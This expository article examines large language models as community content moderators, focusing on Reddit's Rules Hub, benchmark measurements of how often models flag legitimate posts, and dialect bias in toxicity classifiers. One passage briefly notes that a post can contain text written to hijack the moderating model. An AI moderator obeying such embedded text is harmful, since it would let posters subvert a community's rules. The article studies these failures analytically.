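# Language model moderators and the suppression of unusual but legitimate speech

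## How does a language model moderate a community?

Content moderation means deciding which posts stay up in an online community. Reddit is made up of discussion communities called subreddits. Its employees enforce a sitewide content policy, and volunteer moderators enforce the rules that each subreddit has written for itself. The volunteers take most of the community-level actions, according to Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report* for the third quarter of 2023.

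Software has long helped both groups, and it has recently begun to make more decisions on its own. In *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, Bernard (2025) dates machine learning in moderation to around 2016 and describes a faster shift since the arrival of large language models (LLMs), programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Meta said in January 2025 it would use LLMs for a second opinion on some content, and in August TikTok announced it would lay off moderators in favor of AI systems.

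A language model moderator is an LLM that checks posts against a community's rules and flags, holds or removes those it judges to break them. A false positive is a post flagged for breaking a rule it did not break. If the post is then removed or hidden, that is a wrongful removal. Over-enforcement is a pattern of wrongful removals, either overall or for one group of speakers.

### One reply, from prompt to removal

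In a hypothetical cycling community, someone uploads a photo of a rusted chain, and a friend replies, "You absolute criminal. That chain deserves a funeral." The community has a rule against personal attacks.

The simplest way to moderate with an LLM is policy-as-prompt, a setup formalized in the Spotify paper *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025). The operator pastes the rule, as written, into the prompt (the model's input text) along with the reply being moderated. The operator can also add the thread above the reply, or a few sample posts that do and do not break the rule. Nobody trains the model on the community's past removals. The model processes all of this as one piece of text and returns a score, or a label that often comes with a reason.

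The score can come directly from next-word prediction. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, describe how this works in ShieldGemma, a Google model built for content checks. Given a post and a written policy, ShieldGemma computes how probable "Yes" is, compared with "No", as the answer to whether the post violates the policy. The operator then sets a threshold for flagging posts. If the chain joke scores 0.6, it is flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

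Moderators choose what happens when Reddit's Rules Hub, which the company opened to more communities in August 2026, flags a post. Reddit's announcement, quoted in 9to5Mac's *Old Reddit a threat to AI data scraping, says platform*, lists three settings for a triggered rule: "send to queue, filter, or remove". A queued post goes on a list for a moderator to check. Filtering, in Reddit's usual sense, hides a post until a moderator approves it. Removal happens without human review. A mistaken flag on the chain joke would therefore take a moderator a few seconds to check if the rule sends posts to the queue, but the author would lose the whole reply if the rule removes them.

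Users may never find out that their post was removed. In October 2026 Reddit began testing automatic notices to people whose posts a moderator had removed by hand without giving a reason, according to the company's changelog, reprinted in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes*. The notices don't give a reason, and the test excludes comments and anything removed by Automod, Reddit's older filtering bot. Some laws, including the EU's, require platforms to give reasons. Reddit also has a gentler tool, Post Guidance, which acts before publication. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that it can now check links against a community's rules and warn users in time to change the post.

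### What Rules Hub does and where it runs

Reddit's Rules Hub uses LLMs to judge whether a post or comment matches the "intent" of a rule, whereas Automod looks for particular words and patterns. Moderators still write the rules. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) explains that they can test a rule on older posts before turning it on, and read logs afterwards to see why the system acted. Reddit tested the tool for some months with moderators from more than 700 communities, then opened it to newly created communities. Reddit said the tool was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

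In September Reddit extended access to communities that had no Automod setup and to moderators who had signed up for early access. Reddit plans for Rules Hub and two companion tools to eventually take over Automod's enforcement work, but not its other functions, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026).

Rules Hub can enforce only some of a community's rules. ZURB, a design firm, quotes a moderator who found that it could enforce only two of their community's eight. That is one person's report, but Reddit acknowledges the limitation in its September changelog, where it promises model improvements that will let Rules Hub handle rules it could not previously support. Reddit adds that some rules that were off may now turn on, and that it will contact the affected communities first. A model update can therefore change which rules are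 enforced in a community.

Substack, the newsletter platform, offers writers something similar on a smaller scale. A writer types community standards into a text box, and the site automatically hides replies that violate them. It exempts paid subscribers and accounts the writer follows, so any wrongly hidden replies come from strangers and free readers.

### Keyword filters and toxicity classifiers

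Automod is a keyword filter, the oldest kind of moderation tool. A moderator lists forbidden words or patterns, and the bot acts on any post that contains one. If "criminal" is on the list, the bot removes the chain joke. It misses "cr1minal" unless someone listed that too, and it misses any insult in ordinary words. It also cannot read images. Robert Peck, who moderates two very large image-based subreddits, told MIT Technology Review that Automod had still made the work easier because it can check the titles users give their images. A big advantage of a keyword filter is that a moderator can open the list and find the exact line that caught a post.

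Toxicity classifiers came next. Palla and colleagues describe how they are built. Experts write guidelines, human annotators use them to label thousands of posts, and training adjusts a model's internal weights until its output matches the labels. The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google unit. It scores comments for attributes such as toxicity, insult, threat and identity attack. According to a vendor listing, *Google (Jigsaw - Perspective API)*, it supports 18 languages and has more than 1,000 partners. Such a classifier can catch insults that no word list includes, but it scores how closely a comment resembles what annotators labeled toxic, regardless of the community's own rules.

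A classifier also picks up accidental patterns in its training data. Bernard describes how classifiers at Sony PlayStation scored friendly mentions of protected groups as likely discrimination, because the previously moderated content they had learned from mentioned those groups mostly in abuse. When a policy changes, someone has to relabel the old data, which Palla and colleagues say is often impractical.

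Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced, and offers no direct help with migration. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, a forum operator asked whether to switch to general LLMs and was told yes.

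### Guard models and written rules

Some of those substitutes are guard models, language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a fixed list of harms. Meta's Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories, including hate. No such list includes a cycling community's ban on selling used bikes, so these models won't enforce it. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, returns only yes-or-no answers without naming the category of harm, and its developers designed it mainly for conversations between people and chatbots, as Chance and Chang point out. The distinction between guard models and policy-as-prompt is becoming less clear. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, takes whatever policy a developer supplies and returns a decision with an explanation.

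Policy-as-prompt gives the model the community's actual rule and, if the operator includes it, the conversation. With the photo and the thread, a model has a fair chance of recognizing the chain joke as a joke. It still lacks any context that nobody wrote down, for example that these two people have teased each other for years or that the moderators stopped policing swearing long ago.

The model is also sensitive to wording and formatting. Palla and colleagues cite studies in which using bullet points instead of paragraphs, or changing capitalization or spacing, changed LLM performance. They add that thousands of labelled examples dilute one annotator's misreading of a policy, whereas nothing dilutes a bad phrase when the policy is a single paragraph.

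A moderator's written rules are only some of the instructions a language model receives. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes a "prompt stack", in which the model developer's instructions take priority over those of the businesses and communities further down. A moderator's rules sit near the bottom of that stack, and a post can itself contain text written to hijack the model. Neumann and colleagues conclude that prompts alone cannot guarantee how the system will behave. That seems right, though keyword lists and classifiers never offered such a guarantee either, except for exact banned strings.

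### Counting the mistakes

Three quantities come up whenever anyone measures these systems. Suppose a community receives 10,000 posts in a month (all the counts here are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Broke no rule | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |
| Total | 376 | 9,624 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all posts that break a rule, here 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. The false positive rate is the share of rule-abiding posts that the model flags, here 196 out of 9,800, also 2%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break a rule, here 180 out of 376, or about 48%. So more than half of the model's flags are wrong, even though it flags only 2% of rule-abiding posts.

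The low base rate does that. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of rule-breaking posts that the model catches and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If the same model, with the same *c* of 90% and *f* of 2%, moderates a community where 20% of posts break a rule, its precision rises to about 92%. Precision measured in one community therefore can't be assumed to hold in another, and a test set with many rule-breaking posts will overstate the model's precision on a forum with few.

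An average false positive rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 500 of the 9,800 innocent posts come from speakers of a minority dialect, and 50 of the 196 false positives are theirs. Their false positive rate is 10% and everyone else's is about 1.6%, but the overall rate is still 2%.

Platforms' statistics often omit the figures needed for these calculations. In July 2026 Reddit reported, in a post reprinted by Releasebot, that its automated systems had increased enforcement against hate and violence by more than 200% and decreased false positives by over 40%. The second figure could be a fall in the number of false positives, in which case fewer people lost legitimate posts. But Reddit lists it under "Higher Precision", so it may instead be a fall in the share of removals that were mistaken. In that case, three times as many removals with 0.6 times the share of mistakes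 would mean 1.8 times as many wrongful removals as before.

### Wrong by whose rule?

All of these measures assume that somebody knows which posts broke a rule, but the answer depends on which rule is applied. The chain joke is acceptable under a sitewide ban on harassment. It arguably violates a literal reading of "no personal attacks", since it calls someone a criminal. It is acceptable under the community's unwritten practice, because members routinely talk like this and no moderator minds. Community rules can also be stricter than the platform's policy, so a photo-only community may properly remove a polite paragraph of text that the platform allows.

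On Reddit, the rules a community writes down can differ from the ones it enforces. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) extracted the criteria that communities actually enforce. They found large differences between communities that seemed to share norms, including undocumented differences in what language they tolerated. A researcher who compares a model's decisions with moderators' past decisions is measuring agreement with that practice, including the moderators' mistakes and grudges. A researcher who uses the written rules instead will count some behavior that is normal in the community as a violation. Neither choice is wrong, but they can give different false positive rates for the same model on the same posts.

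"Intent", the standard that Rules Hub applies, falls between the two. The model has to infer what moderators meant from what they wrote. Moderators can try a rule on older posts to see where the model's inference departs from what they would have done, and may then reword the rule until the model applies it as they intended. Neumann and colleagues worry that this could gradually turn community guidelines into whatever an AI system can apply.

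### Off-norm speech

Some legitimate posts look more like violations than others. Off-norm speech is legitimate speech whose dialect, style or opinion is unusual for the community where it appears. Three more posts from the cycling community show the range.

One member writes "I been told you that chain was done." This is African American English, a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans, and the stressed "been" means the telling happened long ago. A system trained mostly on other varieties may misclassify the sentence as careless or hostile.

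Another member, a lesbian, invites friends to a "dyke ride" on Sunday. "Dyke" is a reclaimed slur, meaning one that the people it was coined to insult use without contempt. A stranger could use the same word to abuse her, so a moderator can't judge a post by the word alone.

A third member argues politely, and with reasons, against compulsory helmets in a community where nearly everyone favors them. A model, or a moderator writing its prompt, may mistake this unpopular view for trolling or misinformation.

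### The case for automating

Speed is the plainest of the good arguments for using LLMs as moderators. Reddit says its automated systems now act on hateful or violent content in under five seconds on average after detection, down from hours. LLMs also make it faster to change the rules. Bernard reports that Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI who co-founded a company selling LLM moderation, compared the old way of developing policy to "designing airplanes without a wind tunnel". With an LLM, a policy team can test a new wording at once instead of waiting months to retrain classifiers or outsourced staff.

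Another reason to use a model is the burden on human moderators. Contract moderators spend their days looking at material that can seriously harm them, and volunteers spend their evenings working through a queue and maintaining a list of text patterns. A model also applies the same reading of a rule at any hour, regardless of who the member is, which matters in communities whose moderators bend rules to win internal fights. But because it is consistent, a model that misreads a dialect in one post is liable to misread it in the next. Neumann and colleagues would limit LLMs to assisting human decisions, arguing that moderators who stop applying rules lose the knowledge that made them good at it.

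Existing filters also block legitimate speech. Many subreddits block accounts that are new or have little karma, Reddit's running score of other users' votes. In an August announcement quoted by Social Media Today, Reddit called such thresholds "invisible barriers" to newcomers and said it hopes better detection will let communities rely on them less. If it does, some people who now cannot post will be able to.

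The argument for LLM moderators most relevant to unusual speech is that they take context into account, while keyword filters do not. That difference is hard to dispute, but LLMs can still misread context. Kristina Gligoric of Johns Hopkins University told a conference in September 2025 that LLMs, including the newest commercial models at the time, failed to distinguish counterspeech from the speech it quotes to rebut in at least 15–20% of test cases. Prompting the models to reason step by step substantially reduced these false positives.

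## How often do models flag posts that moderators left up?

To estimate how often a model would take down legitimate posts, researchers usually show it posts that moderators left up and count how many it flags. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,989 Reddit communities with 2,885 rules in total.

### GPT-5.2 on 1,989 communities

PluRule contains 13,371 pairs of comments. In each pair, a moderator replied to one comment to say which rule it broke. The other comment comes from the same discussion and drew no such reply. The model sees one comment at a time, together with the community's description and full list of rules, the thread leading up to the comment, the original post and any images. It answers a multiple-choice question about which rule, if any, the comment broke. Communities have seven or eight rules on average, so a typical question has eight or nine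 options, including "No rules broken".

To find violations, the researchers searched about 9 million moderator comments for those that closely matched the wording of a community rule, then had a language model discard any that merely discussed a rule. When three of the researchers labelled 100 moderator comments by hand, their labels agreed with the automatic ones 96 times, so the violating half of the benchmark is fairly reliable. The evidence is weaker for the compliant half, which is the half used to measure false positives.

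The best model tested was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. With full context, it cleared 72.7% of the compliant comments, so it assigned a broken rule to about 27% of the comments that moderators had let stand. It matched 42.6% of the violating comments to the right rule. Overall, it answered about 58% of the 2,834 test pairs correctly. Always answering "No rules broken" would score 50%, since half the comments are compliant.

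The 42.6% understates how many violations the model detected. In one example from a Santa Monica community, a commenter said someone must be working for a businessman, then insulted the businessman. The moderator had cited a rule against calling people paid shills, but GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting others. PluRule scores that as an error, although the comment would have been removed under either rule.

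Accuracy was 69% for civility rules and 63% for self-promotion, but 47% for rules requiring evidence, 44% for relevance and 43% for low effort. These figures combine violating comments with their compliant partners, so the 43% for low effort doesn't mean that the model wrongly flagged 57% of compliant comments, though clearing every comment would have scored higher. Kachwala and colleagues suggest that models do better on rules that most communities share than on rules that need local judgment. Civility and self-promotion, the two most widespread types, fit that explanation, but across all rule types the correlation between how common a type was and how well models handled it was weak.

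More context reduced GPT-5.2's errors slightly, from wrongly flagging 30.8% of compliant comments when it saw only the comment and the rules to 27.3% when it saw everything. Most of the improvement came from adding the original post. More reasoning did not help. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning had reduced false positives in Gligoric's tests on counterspeech, but GPT-5.2 cleared about the same share of compliant comments at its low and high reasoning settings. The largest open-weight Qwen3-VL model tested cleared 72.9% of compliant comments in its ordinary version and only 58.6% in the version trained to reason at length. The reasoning version also caught more violations (40.3% against 31.6%), so it flagged more of both compliant and violating comments.

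### What 27% would mean in a real community

Half of PluRule's comments break a rule, a much higher share than normal. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) found that moderators removed about 2% of comments on average in the communities they followed, ranging from 0.2% in a college football community to 15.7% in a legal advice community. Kim and colleagues put the typical share on Reddit at about 5%.

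If 3% of comments break a rule, 10,000 comments would include 300 violations and 9,700 comments that break no rule. At its benchmark error rate, GPT-5.2 would wrongly flag 27.3% of the 9,700, or about 2,650. It would match about 128 of the 300 violations to the right rule and flag some of the other 172 under the wrong rule. About 5% of the comments it flagged would be violations if it flagged none of those 172, and about 10% would be if it flagged all of them.

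If a community sent these flags to a queue, its moderators would have to read more than a quarter of all comments, and they would approve most of them. Automatic removal would delete all the flagged comments, including those the moderators would have approved. For half the flags to be right, with the same 128 matches, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1.3%, roughly a twentieth of the benchmark figure.

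### Why the live rate may be lower

The 27% figure is probably too high for ordinary comments. Kachwala and colleagues wanted the two comments in each pair to be hard to tell apart, so they took the compliant one from the same discussion as the violation. If several comments qualified, they preferred the one that shared most of its thread with the violation, then the one deeper in the thread, and then the one with the lower vote score. Many of these comments therefore come from arguments that were already heated, and calm threads should contain much less that a model would flag. The sample may represent off-norm speech better, though, because unpopular comments in heated threads are the ones most at risk of suppression.

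The fact that moderators left a comment up is also weak evidence that it followed the rules, since they may never have read it. Kumar and colleagues had two raters reread the comments from r/worldnews, a large news community, on which an older model, GPT-3.5, had disagreed with the moderators. The raters sided with the model on 48% of the comments that it flagged and the moderators left up, including one that read, in full, "Lol you're a fucking idiot".

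If the same were true of GPT-5.2's flags in the example above, about half of them would be justified instead of a tenth or fewer. But then nearly 16% of all comments would have broken a rule, five times the assumed rate. That may be realistic for a huge news forum where moderators can't keep up, but it seems high for most communities.

PluRule also pairs comments written between 2005 and early 2023 with the rules in force in November 2025. If a community banned memes in 2024, a meme allowed in 2019 breaks a rule in the prompt, and a model that flags it is marked wrong. Kachwala and colleagues acknowledge that they can't correct for rules that communities added or dropped.

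The format may also lead the model to flag more comments, because all but one of the options it chooses from are violations and it isn't told that violations are rare. An operator could add that to the prompt. Operators also decide what happens after a flag, and if a flag only sends a comment to a review queue, a wrong flag need not lead to a wrongful removal.

It's hard to say how much all this would lower the figure. If the true rate were 9%, a third of the benchmark's, a model would still wrongly flag about 870 of the 9,700 innocent comments. GPT-3.5's rate on a stream of live comments was roughly 9%.

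### Earlier tests with GPT-3.5

Kumar and colleagues built a benchmark of comments posted in 2016 and 2017 on 95 subreddits, with 500 that moderators had removed and 500 that they had kept for each subreddit. They then gave the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 the subreddits' written rules. In the median subreddit, moderators had removed 83% of the comments that the model flagged.

They then ran a test closer to real use. In late 2023 they collected new comments as people posted them, waited 24 hours to see which ones moderators removed, and ran the model on samples that preserved each community's actual removal rate. The model took no action on Reddit. Its precision fell from 83% to 6.2% on these samples.

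That looks like a collapse, but the model had barely changed in how it treated innocent comments. If *p* is precision, *b* the share of comments that moderators removed and *c* the share of those that the model caught, then the share of left-up comments that it flagged is

*f* = *bc*(1 − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *b*)).

On the benchmark, *b* was 50%, *c* about 43% and *p* 83%, which gives an *f* of about 9%. On the live stream, *b* was 2%, *c* 29% and *p* 6.2%, which again gives about 9%. These figures are rough because they combine averages across communities. Precision fell on the live stream mostly because the base rate was low, though the model also caught a smaller share of violations there.

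Kumar and colleagues distrust the 6.2%. They point to Crossmod, an earlier machine learning tool for Reddit. When moderators reviewed comments that Crossmod had flagged but they had originally left up, they said they would have removed 95% of them. Crossmod is a different system, so the 48% from r/worldnews is better evidence about GPT-3.5. But the 48% comes from a single community with three rules for comments, two of them about personal attacks and hate speech. A similar check in a community with fussier rules might give a different result.

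When Kumar and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 the comment being replied to, it corrected 40% of its false positives. In PluRule, full context reduced GPT-5.2's wrong flags by only about 11%. PluRule reran everything, whereas Kumar and colleagues reran only the comments that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, so their test could not reveal new mistakes.

They also compared the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 on the same comments with the same prompts. Median precision rose from 75% to 83%, while the share of violations caught fell from 63% to 40%. By the same formula, the share of innocent comments flagged fell from about 21% to about 8%. Even with the same rules, a community that switched to the newer release would have had less than half as many wrong flags but missed many more violations.

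Kolla, Salunkhe and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, in *LLM-Mod* (2024). The model cleared 92.3% of 600 compliant posts, wrongly flagging 46, and caught 43.1% of 144 violations. The researchers took the compliant posts from Reddit's "hot" listings, reasoning that moderators would already have dealt with a popular post that broke the rules. A popular post that moderators left up is more likely to be compliant than an obscure reply they left up, but it is also an easy case to judge. Most of the violations were artificial, written by the researchers or generated by ChatGPT.

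One post that GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged was a rant in r/ChangeMyView, where people post opinions for others to challenge. The poster sneered at the song "For He's a Jolly Good Fellow" as a celebration of mediocrity. The model judged this hostile to people who like the song, though the poster hadn't attacked any other member. When the researchers asked the model how confident it was in a decision, it often reversed the decision without giving a new reason.

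| Test | Model | Posts that moderators left up | Share of those flagged | Share of violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, benchmark | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | Kept comments, 2016–17 | about 9% | 43% |
| Kumar and colleagues, live stream | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | Ordinary comments, late 2023 | about 9% | 29% |
| *LLM-Mod* | GPT-3.5 | Popular posts | 7.7% | 43% |
| Kachwala and colleagues | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Comments from threads with a violation | 27% | 43% matched to the right rule |

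The last row doesn't show that newer models over-enforce more, because the tests used very different kinds of innocent posts and none ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 on the same ones. Since GPT-5.2, OpenAI and its competitors have released stronger models, which may do better on all of these tests.

### How often moderators overrule each other

Moderators also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any model could match them. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of moderation logs from 24 subreddits that chose to make them public. Most of these communities are political or controversial. The logs contain 4.3 million approvals and removals, all from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Disputed cases, in which at least two moderators took opposite actions on the same post or comment, account for 13.5% of all actions.

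A "moderator" in these logs can be a bot, usually a keyword filter such as Automod, so it's hard to tell how much of the 13.5% of actions that were disputed reflects disagreement between people. By one of the paper's counts, 54% of disputed actions involved only human moderators. By another, one human acted first and a different human acted last in only 8% of disputes. Humans therefore overruled other humans in roughly 7% or 1% of logged actions, depending on which count is closer to the truth.

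Neither figure can be fairly compared with PluRule's 27%. The logs include only posts and comments on which somebody acted, and most of those got a single action, so a second moderator never recorded an opinion. If two moderators had independently judged every post and comment, they would surely have disagreed more often.

Trolling makes up almost 10% of disputed cases in the logs and 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading (users of one community joining to disrupt another) are also more common among disputed cases. All of these depend on what the user meant. Format rules, such as limits on title length, are rarely disputed because anyone can check them. Only about 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments came with a usable reason, so this breakdown may not describe the rest.

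Keyword filters caused many of the disputes. When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it removed the comment 95% of the time. One filter removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because "tren" was on a list meant to enforce a ban on transgender topics. Another caught a comment in which a European jokingly called himself a "europoor". Moderators often restored such comments, but in some political communities they seldom stepped in when a filter on the word "idiot" removed comments by people calling themselves idiots. A language model that wrongly flags some innocent comments might still be an improvement on these filters.

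Alipour and colleagues then asked six language models to approve or remove 24,000 posts and comments, half of them disputed, meaning that humans had disagreed about the decision. The models saw the community's description and rules but not the surrounding thread. The researchers scored them by macro-F1, which balances precision against the share of cases caught, averaged over approvals and removals. A perfect score is 1, and coin flips score about 0.5 when approvals and removals are evenly split. The models scored between 0.58 and 0.61 on undisputed cases and between 0.39 and 0.52 on disputed ones. GPT-5 Mini, from August 2025, scored 0.59 and 0.42, respectively. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 0.61 and 0.51.

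The models did nearly as well on disputes involving a bot (0.56 to 0.60) as on undisputed human decisions. Most of these disputes were over comments that a filter had removed and a person had restored, so the result gives some support to replacing keyword lists with language models, but the scores are still low. On disputed cases, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with human moderators somewhat more often when they removed something than when they approved it, so its mistakes leaned toward over-enforcement.

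Alipour and colleagues conclude that better models may not solve the problem, because disputed comments are inherently harder to judge. They base this on a difficulty score from RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, which they trained to predict the final decision from the comment's text. The score shows that the comment alone contained little information RoBERTa could use, but these results don't establish whether a much stronger model that could also read the thread would have the same difficulty.

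### Rules that nobody wrote down

Models and moderators disagree partly because communities enforce norms that aren't in their written rules. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to predict removals in 97 subreddits. Its average F1 score was 0.70 when the prompt named the subreddit without giving its rules, and 0.68 when the prompt included the official rules. A much smaller model trained on each community's past removals reached 0.81.

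The researchers offer two explanations for why the written rules didn't help on average. Around 70% of violations are things like incivility, hate speech and spam, which ChatGPT already recognized as unwelcome. For the rest, it is often unclear from the written rules what moderators actually remove. The rules did make a real difference in some communities. In r/fantasyfootball, adding them raised ChatGPT's score from 0.32 to 0.48, still far below the 0.82 of the model trained on past decisions.

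In r/Games, Kim and colleagues found that comments naming certain games or companies were unusually likely to be removed. When they read these comments, they saw that moderators had often removed criticism of game companies, which neither "be civil" nor a ban on low-quality comments obviously covers. A model given r/Games' written rules would probably leave such comments up, and would then be scored as wrong on a benchmark based on past removals. An unwritten ban therefore makes a model look too lenient, even if the comment broke no written rule.

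False positives occur when a community tolerates something that its rules seem to forbid or that a model treats as forbidden everywhere. Members of r/RoastMe, for example, post photos of themselves so that others will insult them. Kumar and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a community for sharing sexual images. False positives made up 68% of GPT-3.5's benchmark errors there, compared with 13% across all the communities they studied. This was often because the model flagged the material that people had come to share.

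Training on past decisions can teach a model a community's habits, but it also teaches the bad ones, which can include moderators' own sensitivities. Kim and colleagues report that in 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the dataset that mentioned "mod". That overstates the everyday risk, because the researchers had balanced the dataset so that half its comments were removals. At a normal removal rate of 5%, the 90% figure would mean removing about a third of comments that mention "mod", which is still well above the normal rate. The researchers also used chatbots to help write 50 neutral comments containing the word, and 16 of their 60 trained classifiers flagged all 50.

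### What Reddit has reported

In July 2026, Reddit reported that false positives had fallen by over 40% while enforcement against hate and violence had risen by over 200%. These figures don't measure how often models flag posts that moderators left up. Social Media Today repeated the false-positive figure without giving a starting rate. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* adds that the new measures cover all English text on the site, with other languages to follow, and that users' exposure to harmful content fell by more than 40%.

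Without the starting rate, nobody can work out how many people lose legitimate posts. Suppose Reddit used to make 1,000 such removals a day and now makes 3,000. If 2% of the old removals were mistakes, there were 20 mistakes a day, and if 30% were, there were 300. A 40% fall in the share of removals that are mistaken would make today's total 36 or 540, while a 40% fall in the number of mistakes would make it 12 or 180. All four totals are consistent with what Reddit announced. Calculating a false positive rate would also require the number of rule-abiding posts the system checked.

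The answer also depends on how Reddit decides that a removal was a mistake. Counting successful appeals misses users who never noticed the removal or didn't bother to appeal. A figure based on staff rechecking a random sample of removals would be much more informative.

Even a well-documented fall would concern only hate and violence under the sitewide policy. Civility is the closest match to these among PluRule's rule types, and GPT-5.2 did best on it. The model scored below the 50% baseline on rules about relevance and low effort. Volunteers write those rules for their own communities, and Reddit's figures don't cover them.

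## Are dialect speakers and second-language writers flagged more often?

Classifiers that predate today's language models flagged harmless posts in African American English several times as often as other harmless posts. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that paid online workers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Among tweets that the workers had not labelled offensive, the classifier labelled 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English (wording typical of tweets from mostly white areas).

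A second classifier, trained on about 100,000 tweets from another dataset, wrongly labeled 26.0% of tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of tweets in white-aligned English. Of the tweets that workers had marked as hateful, abusive or spam, it labeled 30.5% of the white-aligned ones as normal, but only 4.2% of those in African American English.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found similar gaps with classifiers trained on five datasets. The gap was widest for the classifier trained on the same 25,000 tweets, which classified 17.3% of tweets in language associated with Black users as offensive, compared with 6.5% of those in language associated with white users. Nobody had labelled the tweets in this comparison as offensive or not, so part of the gap could reflect a real difference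 in how often the two groups posted offensive tweets.

To test whether particular words explained the gaps, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word. Most of the gaps narrowed, and a few reversed. Among tweets containing a form of the n-word that many Black speakers use without contempt, the classifier was less likely to label the Black-associated tweets as hate speech (57.8% against 64.5%). This suggests that a few words more common in one group's everyday speech produced much of the original gap. They didn't produce all of it, since among tweets containing "bitch", a classifier trained on another of the datasets still labeled the Black-associated ones as hate speech 2.7 times as often as the others.

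### From an annotator's label to a removed post

The bias starts with the people who label the training data. In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday". An annotator who doesn't know this may label the sentence offensive.

A classifier trained on many such labels learns to give higher scores to words and constructions that often appear in posts labeled "offensive". It cannot detect which labels came from an annotator's misreading. In 2019, Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%.

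Finally, an operator picks a threshold and applies it to everyone. If a community removes whatever scores above 80%, the first sentence is removed and the second stays up. Even if a dialect added only 10 points to each score, the community would also remove every harmless post in that dialect that would otherwise have scored between 70% and 80%.

Sap and colleagues tested the first step with an experiment on 1,351 tweets. One group of annotators saw only the tweet. A second also saw its likely dialect and was told to treat that as a clue to the author's race. A third was prompted to think about the author's likely race. The annotators said whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could offend anyone.

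| What annotators knew | African American English tweets rated offensive to anyone | Rated offensive to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The fall in the first column was statistically significant in both groups, but the fall in the second was significant only in the group that thought about race. So the label depends partly on who the annotator thinks is speaking. We can't tell from the experiment which labels were right, because Sap and colleagues had no ratings from speakers of the dialect to compare them with. Three-quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

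Toxicity ratings also vary with annotators' own attitudes. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2022 follow-up by Sap's group. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

Policy-as-prompt avoids this source of the problem, but a language model learns associations from web text and people's ratings of its answers before anyone gives it a policy.

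### Does the gap persist in newer systems?

At least one classifier still in wide use rates tweets in African American English as more toxic, on average, than tweets in standard American English. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, an open model trained on comments released by Jigsaw, on 10,000 tweets in each dialect. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for standard American English, a ratio Ghimire reports as 1.8. Toxic-bert is an older kind of classifier, not a language model moderator, and its developers now recommend a successor that Ghimire didn't test.

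The averages are also higher than a typical tweet's score. Half of the tweets in African American English scored below about 0.05, so a small share with high scores pulled the average up. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, but some of the high-scoring ones may not have been. The test therefore shows a large gap in scores but doesn't give a reliable false positive rate for either group.

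For language models, the evidence is more indirect. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) had three small models from 2024 (Phi-3 Mini, Aya-23 and a cut-down Mistral NeMo) rate the toxicity of statements in standard English and in ten computer-generated English dialects. On average, accuracy in a dialect differed from accuracy in standard English by only 2 to 4 percentage points. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't rule out unequal treatment, because a model that flags more harmless posts in a dialect and misses fewer toxic ones can have the same accuracy. Across all the languages in the study, the models agreed with human ratings only about half the time.

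Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) found a much bigger difference in real posts, though on a different task. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, they asked models which emotions were present in 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many features of African American English, they took the correct answers only from Black annotators who spoke the dialect. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) wrongly labelled these tweets as angry 2.8 times as often as the others, and it missed joy four times as often. Its judgments of anger, disgust and joy agreed more closely with those of annotators who didn't speak the dialect.

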